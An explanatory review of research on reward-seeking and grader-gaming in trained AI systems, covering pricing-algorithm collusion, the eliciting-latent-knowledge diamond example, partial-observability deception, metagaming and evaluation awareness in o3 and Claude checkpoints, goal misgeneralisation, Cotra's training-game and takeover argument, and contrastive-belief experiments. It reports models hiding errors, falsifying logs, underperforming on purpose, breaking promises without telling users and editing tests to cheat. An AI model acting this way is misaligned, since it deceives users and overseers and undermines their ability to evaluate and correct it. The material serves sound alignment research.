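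The experiment suggests that training on persuasion can make false claims more common when the audience cannot check them, even with instructions to be truthful. The limits above make it a poor forecast of how much dishonesty markets would produce. Deception benefits the seller or candidate at the expense of the buyer or voter, but the win rate counts honest and deceptive successes alike. A shop might eventually discover the deception through returns, but a campaign that has won its election may never have reason to look for it.

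### Pricing programs that learn to avoid competition

Training a system for profit can hurt customers even if the system never makes a false statement. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), the economists Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello let simple pricing programs compete in a simulated market. Each program's only reward was its own profit, and the programs had no instruction to cooperate and no way to communicate. They learned to charge well above the competitive price, the price that results when each firm does the best it can against its rivals' current prices. They usually gained around 70% to 90% of the extra profit a monopoly would have made.

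The programs used Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning. Each kept a table with an estimated value for every price it could charge after every combination of recent prices. After each round, it updated the entry it had used:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit + δ × best value in the next situation)

Here α sets how fast the program learns, and δ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight it gives to future profits. The next situation includes the rival's latest price, so a program can learn that cutting its price now leads to lower profits later.

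Suppose two shops each earn €10 a day when both charge a high price and €6 when both charge a low one. A shop that undercuts its rival earns €15 that day, so undercutting pays if the rival keeps its price high. But if the rival retaliates, and both charge the low price for two days before returning to the high one, the shop that undercut earns 15 + 6 + 6 = €27 over three days, less than the €30 it would have earned by keeping its price high. The threat of retaliation therefore keeps both prices high. The programs behaved in roughly this way. When the economists forced one to cut its price, the other cut too, and both then gradually returned to their earlier prices.

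Economists disagree about how far this applies to real markets. One objection is that the original programs needed the equivalent of dozens of years to learn. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) explains that a program cannot learn to cooperate while its rival is still trying prices at random, because such a rival does not punish price cuts. More advanced programs in the same simulated market learned much faster in some runs.

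Another objection is that researchers may have studied the wrong programs. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) points out that most experiments use Q-learning, although there is no evidence that firms widely use it to set prices. Even with Q-learning, collusion can disappear if the programs try random prices often enough. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) reports that programs can keep prices close to monopoly levels when they learn only from the prices they actually charged. Programs that also calculate what other prices would have earned end up with competitive prices.

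Prices can also rise without Q-learning or threats. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) describes experiments in which large language models reached prices above the competitive level by themselves, and in which small changes to their instructions made a large difference. It also describes a case where prices approach the monopoly level even though neither firm's program can punish the other. Customers pay the high price either way, but a regulator that looks for retaliation would miss such cases.

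The best-known evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations. In local markets with two stations, margins rose by 28% when both adopted pricing software, according to *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025). Stations with no local competitor saw no change. This pattern suggests that the software weakened competition, though it does not show how. If the software had only been better at judging what drivers would pay, stations without a competitor should have gained too. *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) says there is still no consensus on how far the problem extends, partly because firms keep their data confidential and there is no clear standard for detecting collusion.

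The law may not help customers even where the effect is real. Collusion normally requires an agreement, so high prices set by programs that never communicate are generally lawful. The American cases so far have involved people who agreed to fix prices, such as poster sellers on Amazon who wrote code to carry out their agreement.

When a petrol station's pricing program is rewarded for profit, charging a driver €2 more for a tank they would have bought anyway raises the program's reward by the €2 the driver loses. Profit would fall only if enough drivers bought less or went elsewhere, and they have less reason to go elsewhere when a competing station's program has learned to charge the same.

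## What does a model learn about the world and about its graders?

Training on a score favours any knowledge that helps a system tell high-scoring behaviour from low-scoring behaviour. Some of this knowledge is about the world, meaning what happened or will happen. The rest is about the measurement, meaning how people or software record events and judge the record. The support assistant may learn that the customer's card has expired, which is knowledge about the world, and that raters dislike bluntness and see only the transcript, not the payment records, which is knowledge about the measurement.

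Predicting a score usually takes both. A customer who finds out during the conversation that the refund has failed will probably complain, and the complaint will lower the rating. An assistant that can't tell failed payments from slow ones will therefore predict some ratings wrongly. But where the record is wrong, knowing how the record looks predicts the score better than knowing what happened. Suppose raters approve every conversation in which the problem looks solved, and 1,000 conversations divide up like this:

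| | Looks solved | Looks unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Problem solved | 650 | 50 |
| Problem not solved | 60 | 240 |

A system that predicts approval whenever the problem was actually solved gets 890 of the 1,000 ratings right, while one that predicts approval whenever the problem looks solved gets them all right. The two differ only on the 110 conversations with misleading transcripts, where knowing more about payments would not improve the predictions.

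*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) cites a similar case in medical imaging, in which a pneumonia classifier learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray instead of features of the disease. The hospital is a fact about the record's origin, and it helped predict the label.

A system can exploit the measurement without a concept of a grader. In 2017, OpenAI's announcement of work by Christiano, Leike and colleagues described a simulated robot hand being trained to grasp a ball using human comparisons. The hand learned to hover between the ball and the camera, so that it only seemed to grasp the ball. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) mentions this as an early case of people misinterpreting what they observed. People preferred clips that looked like grasping, and training made the movements in those clips more likely, so the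 program controlling the hand did not need to represent cameras or raters. *Physics of RL* describes the extreme case, a model that memorises a good action for every training environment and earns high reward without representing reward.

### The guarded diamond

A more capable system may have worked out that the record is wrong and still not report it. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, explore this possibility with a thought experiment. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault whose machinery is too complicated for people to operate. Its predictor takes recent camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge some of the predicted videos, another model learns to predict their judgements, and the system looks for actions whose predicted video people would like.

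Some of these actions protect the diamond. Others let it disappear but leave a fake in its place, or tamper with the camera so that it still shows a diamond. The predicted videos look equally good. But to predict what a hacked camera will show, the predictor must somehow take the hacking into account. Christiano, Cotra and Xu use the term "latent knowledge" for information like this, which the predictor uses internally but the video does not reveal.

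One remedy is to add a "reporter" that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" Developers would train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope that its answers remained truthful in harder cases.

Two very different reporters could do well in this training. A *direct translator* converts what the predictor has worked out into human terms. The predictor might keep track of what is at every point in space, while a person thinks of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country. The direct translator finds the diamond among the points and gives the matching answer. A *human simulator* instead works out what a person would conclude from seeing the actions and the predicted video.

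| What happens to the diamond | Direct translator: is it there? | Human simulator: is it there? |
|---|---|---|
| It stays in place | Yes | Yes |
| A robber visibly takes it | No | No |
| A robber takes it and undetectably fakes the video | No | Yes |

The reporters' answers differ only in the last row, where people would give the wrong label. The support company would have the same problem if it asked its assistant whether customers had received their refunds and checked the answers against transcripts.

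### Which reporter would training produce?

If people label every training case correctly, both reporters get the same training score. Christiano, Cotra and Xu say it is not obvious which one training would produce.

Mistaken labels favour the human simulator over the honest direct translator, because the simulator copies the mistakes. Suppose people label 10,000 answers and get 50 wrong, and each reporter gives its own answer a probability of 99%. If training minimises the sum of −ln P, as it does for reward models, where P is the probability a reporter gives to the human label, the human simulator's total loss is about 100 and the direct translator's is about 330, so an error rate of one in 200 more than triples the direct translator's loss.

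The human simulator may also be easier to learn. A comment on *ARC's first technical report*, a discussion of the same proposal, argues that predicting which observations will get good labels is easier than inferring which states of the world the labels are meant to identify. The data include the observations but not the intended states.

However, the predictor must already represent the situation, so Christiano, Cotra and Xu consider it plausible that translating this representation may be the most natural way to answer questions. A human simulator also has to reproduce how people reason, which takes extra computation. How much this favours translation depends on how closely the predictor's concepts match ours. If it stored "diamond in the vault" as a single fact, translation would be simple, but if it tracked the position of every particle, translation could be harder than imitating a person.

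A commenter on *article review discovering latent knowledge burns ye et al* objects to the idea that training must find whatever fits the labels best, because rewards strengthen particular computations inside a network. The commenter is also suspicious of the claim that only a perfect judge of honesty could train an honest reporter. This is a good reason not to treat the human simulator as inevitable, but Christiano, Cotra and Xu don't need it to be, because they want a training method that works even in the worst case. They reject a method as soon as they can describe one plausible way for it to fail, so a rejection doesn't show how often the method would fail.

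In principle, developers could tell the reporters apart using two cases with identical videos, one in which the diamond is safe and one in which it has been stolen. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a proposal based on such pairs. A human simulator would give the same answer in both cases, so a reporter whose answers differ must be using something other than the video. That could still be something unrelated to the theft, such as a detail of the camera's wiring.

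In 2021, Christiano, Cotra and Xu hoped that a year's work would bring significant progress towards a solution, or at least a clear sense of why the problem is hard. In 2024, Lang and colleagues still described the problem as unsolved.

### When raters see only part of what happened

The diamond example is about what a system reports. Lang and colleagues studied what a policy learns to do when it can see the whole situation but the people comparing its behaviour see only part of it, a condition known as partial observability. In their model, a rater looks at the record, considers which courses of events could have produced it, and judges by the average:

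apparent value = sum over possible courses of events of (probability in the rater's mind × true value)

If the same events always produce the same record, RLHF with unlimited comparisons learns this apparent value, up to a constant, and then trains the policy to maximise it. Raters overestimate a policy in some cases and underestimate it in others, so on average

apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation

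Lang and colleagues use these quantities to define two kinds of failure, in each case by comparison with the policy that is truly best:

- *Deceptive inflation*: the policy has a higher apparent value, and raters overestimate it by more.
- *Overjustification*: raters underestimate the policy by less, but its true value is lower.

They proved that whenever RLHF prefers another policy to the truly best one, that policy must show at least one of these failures. This follows from the equation, because a policy with higher apparent value and lower true value must have either more overestimation or less underestimation.

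In one of their examples, an AI assistant installs software on a user's computer, and the rater reads only the log. The assistant first installs the graphics drivers, which is worth 1 point. It can then stop or try to install CUDA, a package that lets programs use the graphics chip. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The assistant can also suppress error messages, so that a failed installation leaves the same log as no attempt. Suppose a hidden failure subtracts 1 more point because the user minds the concealment, and CUDA installs successfully half the time.

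When CUDA does not appear in the log, the rater has to guess whether the assistant hid a failure or stopped. The table shows the results for a rater who thinks a hidden failure is 50% likely and one who thinks it is 90% likely.

| After installing the drivers | True value | Apparent value at 50% suspicion | Apparent value at 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA and log any error | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
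| Try CUDA and hide any error | 3 | 4.5 | 3.3 |

The figure of 4.5 is the average of two equally likely outcomes. Either the installation succeeds, for a total of 11, or it leaves a silent log, which the rater values at −2, halfway between 1 for stopping and −5 for a hidden failure. Hiding errors therefore looks better to the rater than logging them, although it is worth less, an effect called deceptive inflation. With a penalty of 1 point, the assistant learns to hide errors unless the rater's suspicion is above 5/6. In simulations, the behaviour switched exactly where the theory predicted.

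More suspicion does not always help. If CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, the assistant should stop after the drivers, for 1 point, because trying openly is worth −2.5 on average. But a rater who is 90% sure that the assistant is hiding a failed installation will value stopping at −4.4. RLHF then favours trying openly, even though the installation will probably fail, because the log shows the rater what happened. This fault is called overjustification. The support assistant could likewise start making customers confirm every small step in writing, so that raters could see how much work it was doing.

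The discrepancy would disappear if the rater knew exactly how the assistant behaves and reasoned perfectly. A rater who knew that the assistant always hides errors would treat every silent log as a failure, so hiding would appear to be worth its true value of 3 points. Raters rarely have this knowledge, and the assistant's policy changes during training.

Even if developers know what raters believe and correct for it, that may not be enough. In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant was prepared to hide errors, so developers cannot learn from any number of comparisons whether people value these two cases differently. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that real people do not calculate averages over complete sequences of events. They consider their model optimistic and expect problems in practice to be at least as bad as those it predicts.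 As with the robot hand, the policy in these examples does not need to represent the rater or intend to deceive anyone.

### What models know about their graders

Language models can also learn about graders explicitly, from texts about AI training or by reasoning about the task. Marks and colleagues (2025) gave a model documents describing the biases of reward models and trained it to exploit some of them. The model then also exploited biases it had only read about. Simple reinforcement of particular habits can't easily explain this, because the model had to apply what the documents described. But the researchers had deliberately trained it to exploit biases, so the experiment does not show that ordinary training would have the same effect.

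Models also reason about graders without any such documents or instructions. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya examined checkpoints (saved copies) of the reasoning model o3 from part of its reinforcement learning. This training was meant to improve the model's abilities and came before any safety training. The post defines "metagaming" as reasoning about scoring or oversight that is not part of the task as described.

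On tests of whether it would behave well, the share of samples in which the model wrote that it was probably in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. It never wrote this on tests of ability. Metagaming in the wider sense increased on both kinds of test. In one environment, metagaming rose steadily while the length of the model's reasoning hardly changed, so longer reasoning cannot explain the increase there.

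The model's written reasoning about grading was often specific. In an impossible coding task, the model wrote about whether hidden tests would run after it submitted its answer. In another task, it wrote about whether a language model would score its reply or the score would depend on certain keywords. It increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever might be checking its work, and sometimes searched its files for a grader it assumed was there. These guesses could be wrong about what a test rewarded.

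Metagaming was much rarer in ordinary use. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report confirmed cases in about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT replies and 0.01% of recent internal conversations with OpenAI's coding tool. These figures cover only cases that appeared in the models' written reasoning.

A model may reason about its grader without writing that reasoning down. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, has a section on "unverbalized grader awareness" in training transcripts. In *claude mythos preview hides its reasoning*, akulakov quotes one passage, which comes from a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. The tool's output included "the grader likely checks Open XML restrictions", a reference to a format for office documents, but the model's written reasoning did not mention this. Akulakov calls it hidden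 reasoning about deception. The quoted words alone show only that the model's internal activity carried information about what would be checked, and the translation may contain errors.

### Knowing what a grader rewards and acting on it

A model can represent what its grader rewards without changing its behaviour. In one test of o3's checkpoints, the model filled in a survey about its wishes for more power and was then asked to give a safety board a copy of its answers. As training went on, it reasoned increasingly about what the test would reward, but the rate at which it falsified the copy fluctuated with no significant net change.

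Later training, including safety training, changed the two rates differently. The table shows the share of samples in the late checkpoint and in the released version of o3.

| Test | Metagaming | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure to falsify a log | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Incentive to underperform on questions | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

The fall in the log test may not be an improvement, because Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not tell whether the model had stopped reasoning about oversight or had only stopped writing it down. If it behaved well because it expected to be watched, it might behave worse when it believed that nobody was watching.

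*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a simpler test, in which a field in the prompt suggested that an odd number would earn a reward, although the instructions called for something else. Late checkpoints of o3 followed the hint more often than early ones. They did so when the field was named "reward", "score" or "grade", but not when it was named "cost" or "loss", so they were responding to the word's meaning and not just to any conspicuous hint. Some still followed the hint after the prompt had said that this would be misaligned and that people would review their reasoning. In these cases the model sometimes concluded that the threat of review was a bluff.

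Even this does not show why the model acted as it did. The model may pursue reward for its own sake or as a means to something else, and Schoen comments that "we can't tell what it is". Readers can find support for almost any interpretation in long, tangled reasoning about what the testers want.

More recent system cards try to separate awareness from its effects. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used readings of the model's internal activity to score test transcripts from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness (recognising that a situation is a test). Scores from 2 to 5 mean that the evidence is weak or the awareness is unconnected to anything the model does. A score of 6 or more means that the readings link the awareness to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts scored at least 6, up from 36% for Claude Opus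 5.5. But cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even whether it made it better or worse.

In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's models a task with a tempting shortcut. Some runs included a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. This line cut the share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut from 34% to 7%, and the share for the earlier Fable 5.1 from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls the work very tentative, and the line may have reminded the model to behave well rather than changed its view of what would score highly.

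Some of what looks like a response to graders may be habit. The critical essay *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade* distinguishes "reward-instilled reflexes" from "flexible reward-pursuit". For example, a coding assistant may exaggerate its success because graders used to reward this. If it keeps exaggerating even after a user has objected and it has acknowledged the complaint, it is not adapting its behaviour to please anyone. The essay also objects to treating metagaming as suspicious, arguing that any capable language model will consider where its prompt came from.

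The essay accepts that models sometimes adapt to what they believe a grader wants. Schoen replies that evidence for this is growing across many models, and points to experiments that change a model's beliefs about its grader and measure whether its behaviour follows. The two explanations predict different behaviour from the support assistant once it learns that raters can now see the payment records. Its false promises of refunds should continue if they are a reflex, but stop if it makes them because it believes raters can't check.

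## Do trained models come to aim at the score itself?

A model aims at something if it tends to pick actions that it expects will bring that thing about. For example, an assistant that aims at closing tickets would look for a new way to close them if the old one stopped working. By this standard, neither high rewards nor knowledge of the grader is enough to show that a model aims at the score.

Textbooks tend to define an agent's goal as maximising its score. Maier and colleagues point out that the most influential introduction to reinforcement learning describes agents whose goal is to maximise their total reward. They call the broader belief that training produces a model satisfying its objective the "Objective Satisfaction Assumption". They argue against it by pointing to the errors that remain after training, but this does not establish what the model aims at, or whether it aims at anything.

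### Reward as a source of habits

The researcher Alex Turner has defended the view that reward shapes a model's behaviour without becoming what the model aims at. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) uses Turner's example of an agent that picks up trash. Part of the agent's network makes it reach out when it sees trash. Reaching out earns a reward, so training strengthens that part. The agent then responds more strongly to trash, without ever needing to represent reward.

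Training that selects for high reward does not necessarily produce a system that pursues reward, because it also selects for whatever accompanies reward during training. If an agent earns a reward exactly when it fills a bin, and the bin is the only red object in the room, training favours approaching red objects just as much as it favours pursuing reward. Similarly, evolution selected for reproductive success, but people tend to care more about food and love than about having as many descendants as possible, as Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) note in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

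This view predicts that a trained system forced to choose between doing its task without reward and getting the reward without doing the task would usually do the task, or whatever else its habits favoured. When Anthropic led a version of Claude step by step towards rewriting its own reward function, the model almost never rewrote it. This result gives the view some support, although a model can aim at a high score without tampering with the software that records it.

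The argument is weaker for language models than for simple agents. If an agent starts with no concept of reward, early training has no reward-directed computation to strengthen. But a language model has already been trained on text about rewards, tests and graders before reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen any use of those concepts that raises its score. A large network could also learn to run its own search procedure, which might optimise reward even though the training method only reinforces what worked.

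### Learning the wrong goal

Experiments with simple agents show that a system can learn a coherent aim other than the reward or the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin gave reward, and in training it was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the right.

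This is goal misgeneralisation. In the formal definition, it occurs when a system earns little reward in a new situation and its behaviour still looks goal-directed:

P(behaviour | a system pursuing some goal) > P(behaviour | an arbitrary policy)

The second condition separates goal misgeneralisation from incompetence. An agent that froze or fell into every pit would also miss the coin, but its behaviour would not suggest that it was pursuing any goal.

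An agent can succeed often without having learned the right goal. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, while a program that moved and jumped to the right at random got it in 55.50%. The small difference could come from the agent being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Varying the coin's position slightly during training largely solved the problem. Langosco and colleagues' agents pursued the coin far more reliably when it was placed randomly in 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere.

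Agents can also learn to aim for something that is only a step towards the intended goal. In another game, agents earned a reward for each chest they opened, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were scarce. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agents routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the surplus keys were worthless and collecting them delayed the reward.

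The aim an agent learns depends partly on what its network picks up most easily. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, following colour rather than shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape usually mattered more than colour in their mazes. In each study, every rewarded object in training had both features, so the reward did not determine which one the agent would follow.

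Brown and Young also found that earlier training still affects what agents pursue after later training. They trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular shape and colour, then trained most of them in a second stage with another object. Tests on 276 pairs of objects showed fairly consistent preferences. A single score for each object predicted which of two the agent would reach more often in about 90% of the pairs not used to calculate the scores. Agents continued to favour features from the first stage even when these had played no part in the second. If the two training objects shared a feature, agents valued it more and learned less about the new one, so reversing the order of training could change what an agent pursued. Knowing the final reward would therefore not be enough to predict an agent's aims.

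*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) doubts that such cases are good evidence about dangerous AI. Many of them involve very simple systems, and none comes close to the catastrophic pursuit of a wrong goal. Any current language model can explain why collecting keys and ignoring chests would be a mistake. This is a fair objection to extrapolating from video games, but a model that can explain the intended goal may still not act on it. The earlier sections described models that reasoned correctly about what people wanted and did something else.

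### The case for playing to the grader

A capable language model might learn to work out what the grader wants in each new situation. Cotra argues in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022) that training would favour this strategy, and calls it "playing the training game". Such a model makes its behaviour look as good as possible to the people in charge, and disregards their intent whenever that earns more reward.

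Cotra imagines a company that trains one very powerful model on human feedback across a wide range of tasks. The model would understand its own training well, because its data would be full of information about machine learning and human psychology, and because the company would want it to do AI research. Its raters would also make systematic mistakes. Cotra suggests that if the Catholic Church had trained such a model in the 1400s, the model would have scored higher by hiding its knowledge that the Earth goes round the Sun. A model that aims for high ratings outscores an honest one in cases like this, and can do just as well in all others.

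More careful raters and more varied tests would change which mistakes a model could exploit, but it would still score highest by exploiting those that remained. An honest model could at best score as well as a deceptive one, and only if training contained no situation in which the model could tell that deception would raise its score.

Cotra's claim about the model's strategy does not depend on whether the model values reward for its own sake. A model with some other goal could also seek high rewards, because they would let it survive training. Either model would behave well while people controlled its rewards. Cotra expects that once many copies were doing work people could no longer follow, taking control would serve either goal better than continuing to behave well.

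The argument assumes that companies race to build the most powerful models they can, that this kind of training produces models able to advance science on their own, and that the companies take only obvious precautions against a takeover. Cotra adopted the first and last assumptions to make the problem clear, not as forecasts.

Some researchers reply that honesty may be a simpler strategy, which training would find first and then keep. Cotra answers that it would be risky to rely on training being strong enough to produce a world-changing model but too weak to find a strategy that predictably gets more reward. That answer is less persuasive if the extra reward is small or the deceptive strategy rarely comes up. Mallen and Shlegeris think that many current models don't learn some hacks that would increase their reward because they never try them during training.

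### Which aims does selection favour?

Mallen and Shlegeris treat the rival views as different answers to the question of which patterns inside a model lead to behaviour that causes training to keep those patterns. They describe three kinds of pattern that could do equally well if reward were the only factor.

*Fitness-seekers* aim to be kept, or aim for something that leads directly to being kept, such as reward. *Schemers* aim to be kept because it would help them achieve some other long-term goal. *Kludges* are bundles of narrower aims and habits, such as passing tests and agreeing with users, that together earn a high reward.

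At their best, all three would behave the same way in training. Developers might tell some of them apart with an "honest test", in which they credibly offer the model a high reward for doing something harmful. The table shows what to expect from each of the three and, for comparison, from a model that has the intended goal.

| What drives the model | Response to the offer | Behaviour after release |
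|---|---|---|
| Reward | Accepts | Probably continues to do what scoring would favour |
| Keeping its influence | Declines, to avoid detection | Tries to look desirable enough to stay in use |
| A long-term goal | Declines, to avoid detection | Seeks power that would serve the goal |
| A bundle of habits | Depends on which habits the offer triggers | Depends on the bundle, and may resemble training |
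| The intended goal | Declines | Pursues the intended goal |

A model that accepted would reveal something about itself, but a refusal would fit both the best case and the worst.

If the grader makes mistakes, a model that pursues the intended goal earns less than the maximum reward, so training selects against it. Mallen and Shlegeris leave open the possibility that training produces such a model anyway, because training never reaches the maximum and the result also depends on what the model was inclined to do beforehand. Learning to imitate human writing may incline it towards the intended goal from the start. General aims such as reward-seeking may be simpler to represent than a long list of habits, but habits are quicker to apply. A great many long-term goals could also lead to scheming, and some researchers think this makes schemers more likely.

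Training on a wide variety of tasks should favour general aims over separate habits for each kind of task. When a model has no habit for a new kind of task but can work out what would score well, training strengthens its tendency to work that out. But if a company uses only a few kinds of grader, the model may need only one habit for each.

The framework is more useful for organising these possibilities than for predicting which will occur. A follow-up post, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), says that the framework omits how an AI system might revise its motives by reflecting on them, and that this could be the main influence. The post also predicts that AI systems that communicate and remember more will pass motives on to one another, much as people do through culture.

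### Why training may not tell two models apart

Like the two reporters in the diamond example, a model that tracks the grader and one that tracks the intended goal can look alike throughout training, because training responds only to outputs and their scores. The two models score equally well whenever the grader is right, and the one that tracks the grader scores higher when the grader is wrong.

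The remedy for the coin-collecting agent therefore does not work here. Developers could move the coin so that running to the right no longer earned reward, but they cannot set up a training task in which doing what the grader rewards earns less reward than doing something else. A model that aims at the score earns less than one that aims at the intended task only when it guesses wrongly about its grader. Removing the grader's mistakes would remove the score-seeking model's advantage, but the two models would then earn the same reward.

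*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) analyses a model that chooses among several fixed policies, each with some probability. Training adjusts these probabilities to raise the average reward. The probability of any policy that earns less than the best one shrinks towards zero. When policies tie for best, the one that started with a higher probability increases its lead.

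Suppose the support assistant does whatever will solve the problem 30% of the time, whatever the grader will like 20% of the time, and something useless otherwise. The first two policies always earn a reward of 1 and the third earns 0. By the time the useless policy has fallen to 1%, the equations give the first policy about 82% and the second about 17%. If the two had started the other way round, the grader-tracking policy would have had the 82%. The rewards would be the same in both cases, so nobody could tell from the training curve which had happened. (The reweighting formula for RLHF would instead leave the ratio between the two policies unchanged.)

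Barzdukas and colleagues then built a language model that behaves this way. They trained a small model on example answers from two invented characters. Alice correctly answers questions labelled "Distribution: A" and refuses those labelled "Distribution: B", while Bob does the opposite. The questions under the two labels were identical. After this stage, the model answered as each character about half the time and got 40% of the questions right under either label.

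The researchers next used reinforcement learning on questions with label A only, rewarding correct answers. Accuracy rose to 63% on those questions and fell to zero on the same questions with label B. It fell because training had selected Alice, who refuses to answer questions with label B, not because the model had forgotten the answers. In another version that used years as labels, training on tasks marked 2025 left the model underperforming on tasks marked 2026 and 2027.

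Real models do not come with two ready-made characters, and the researchers present their work as proof that such failures can happen, without claiming that naturally occurring ones look like this. Their work does show that a model's training scores can rise while it gets much worse elsewhere, even when it has all the ability it needs.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Two models may behave alike because the grader rewards what the developers want. One way to tell them apart is to make them believe that the grader rewards one thing and the developers want another. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach. The paper comes from a project by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. It measures reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour changes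 when its beliefs about its grader change.

The researchers finetuned the model on thousands of invented news articles, company memos, academic papers and other documents that presented claims about what a grader rewards as true. They did not state the grader's preferences in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve them or realise it was being tested. The documents never showed an AI model acting on these preferences, so the model could not simply copy the behaviour.

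Changing only a model's belief about what the grader prefers was not enough to show whether the model was seeking the grader's approval. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, describes a model that the team had trained to please OpenAI's leadership. After reading that European law favoured a certain programming style, the model inferred that the leadership preferred it too, and adopted it. A model that adopts the grader's favourite style might likewise be trying to serve users, on the assumption that they share the grader's taste.

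Each experiment therefore sets the grader against a rival authority and uses two copies of the model. One copy learns that the grader rewards a feature *f* and the rival prefers its opposite, and the other copy learns the reverse:

grader gap = rate of *f* when the grader rewards *f* − rate of *f* when the rival prefers *f*

If the first copy uses single quotation marks in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that ignored both authorities would have a gap of about zero, and one that followed the rival would have a negative gap.

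The team used three choices of programming style that don't affect whether a program is correct, such as single or double quotation marks. The authorities were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, for comparison, a fictional EU law. To test every combination, the team finetuned 36 copies of each of four checkpoints from o3's reinforcement learning, again without safety training.

Across 14 programming tests, the average gap in the grader's favour grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones, whichever other authority it was compared with. Gaps between the other authorities changed much less. If later checkpoints had simply become better at learning from documents or more obedient to authority in general, those gaps should have grown too.

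### When honesty depends on the grader

Quotation marks are harmless, so the researchers repeated the experiment, this time testing honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool that it needed to complete its task. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing tasks by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

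| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke promises at close to the 87% rate before the documents were introduced, so the documents did not teach it to do so. It largely stopped when they said that the grader rewarded honesty, even though they also said that the leadership wanted the task done. Both sets of documents lowered the early checkpoint's rate well below its starting level. The team suspects that so much text about honesty made honest behaviour more likely in general, which is a reason to look at the gap between the two rates rather than either rate alone.

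A second test, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator, showed the same pattern. In one transcript that the team picked as an illustration, the late checkpoint wrote in its reasoning that the leadership regarded any broken commitment as a failure, and then that its answers were usually graded on whether the tests passed. It made the promise, broke it and did not tell the user.

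The team also tried the method on models whose aims it thought it knew: three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, which it had trained to please the user, the grader and the leadership respectively. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority each time. On the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers think this happened because the training had not taken hold well, but they also found that the original model already leaned towards the grader.

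Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, provided two further models, which it had trained on programming tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. The average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points in its version of gpt-oss-120b, up from 33 in the original, and 15 points in its version of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, up from 2. These figures cover one style choice on short tasks. The difference between the two models fits Redwood's impression that the training had changed Kimi less deeply, although documents about OpenAI's graders may also have had less effect on a model from another company.

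A model can hack its reward without seeking reward, because the hack may be only a learned reflex, such as adding a line that skips difficult tests. But the two models became more responsive to the documents even though these never mentioned editing tests. This suggests that the models had learned something broader than specific hacks.

### How much the experiment settles

The results are strong evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model's behaviour depend more on its beliefs about the grader. They do not show how the o3 that OpenAI released would behave, because the checkpoints had no safety training. Safety training might restore the developers' priority, or it might teach the model that its graders reward good behaviour. The two outcomes would look the same until the model believed that the graders had changed. Finished models may still have the tendency, since gpt-oss-120b,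 which OpenAI released as a finished product, had a gap of 33 points before anyone trained it to cheat.

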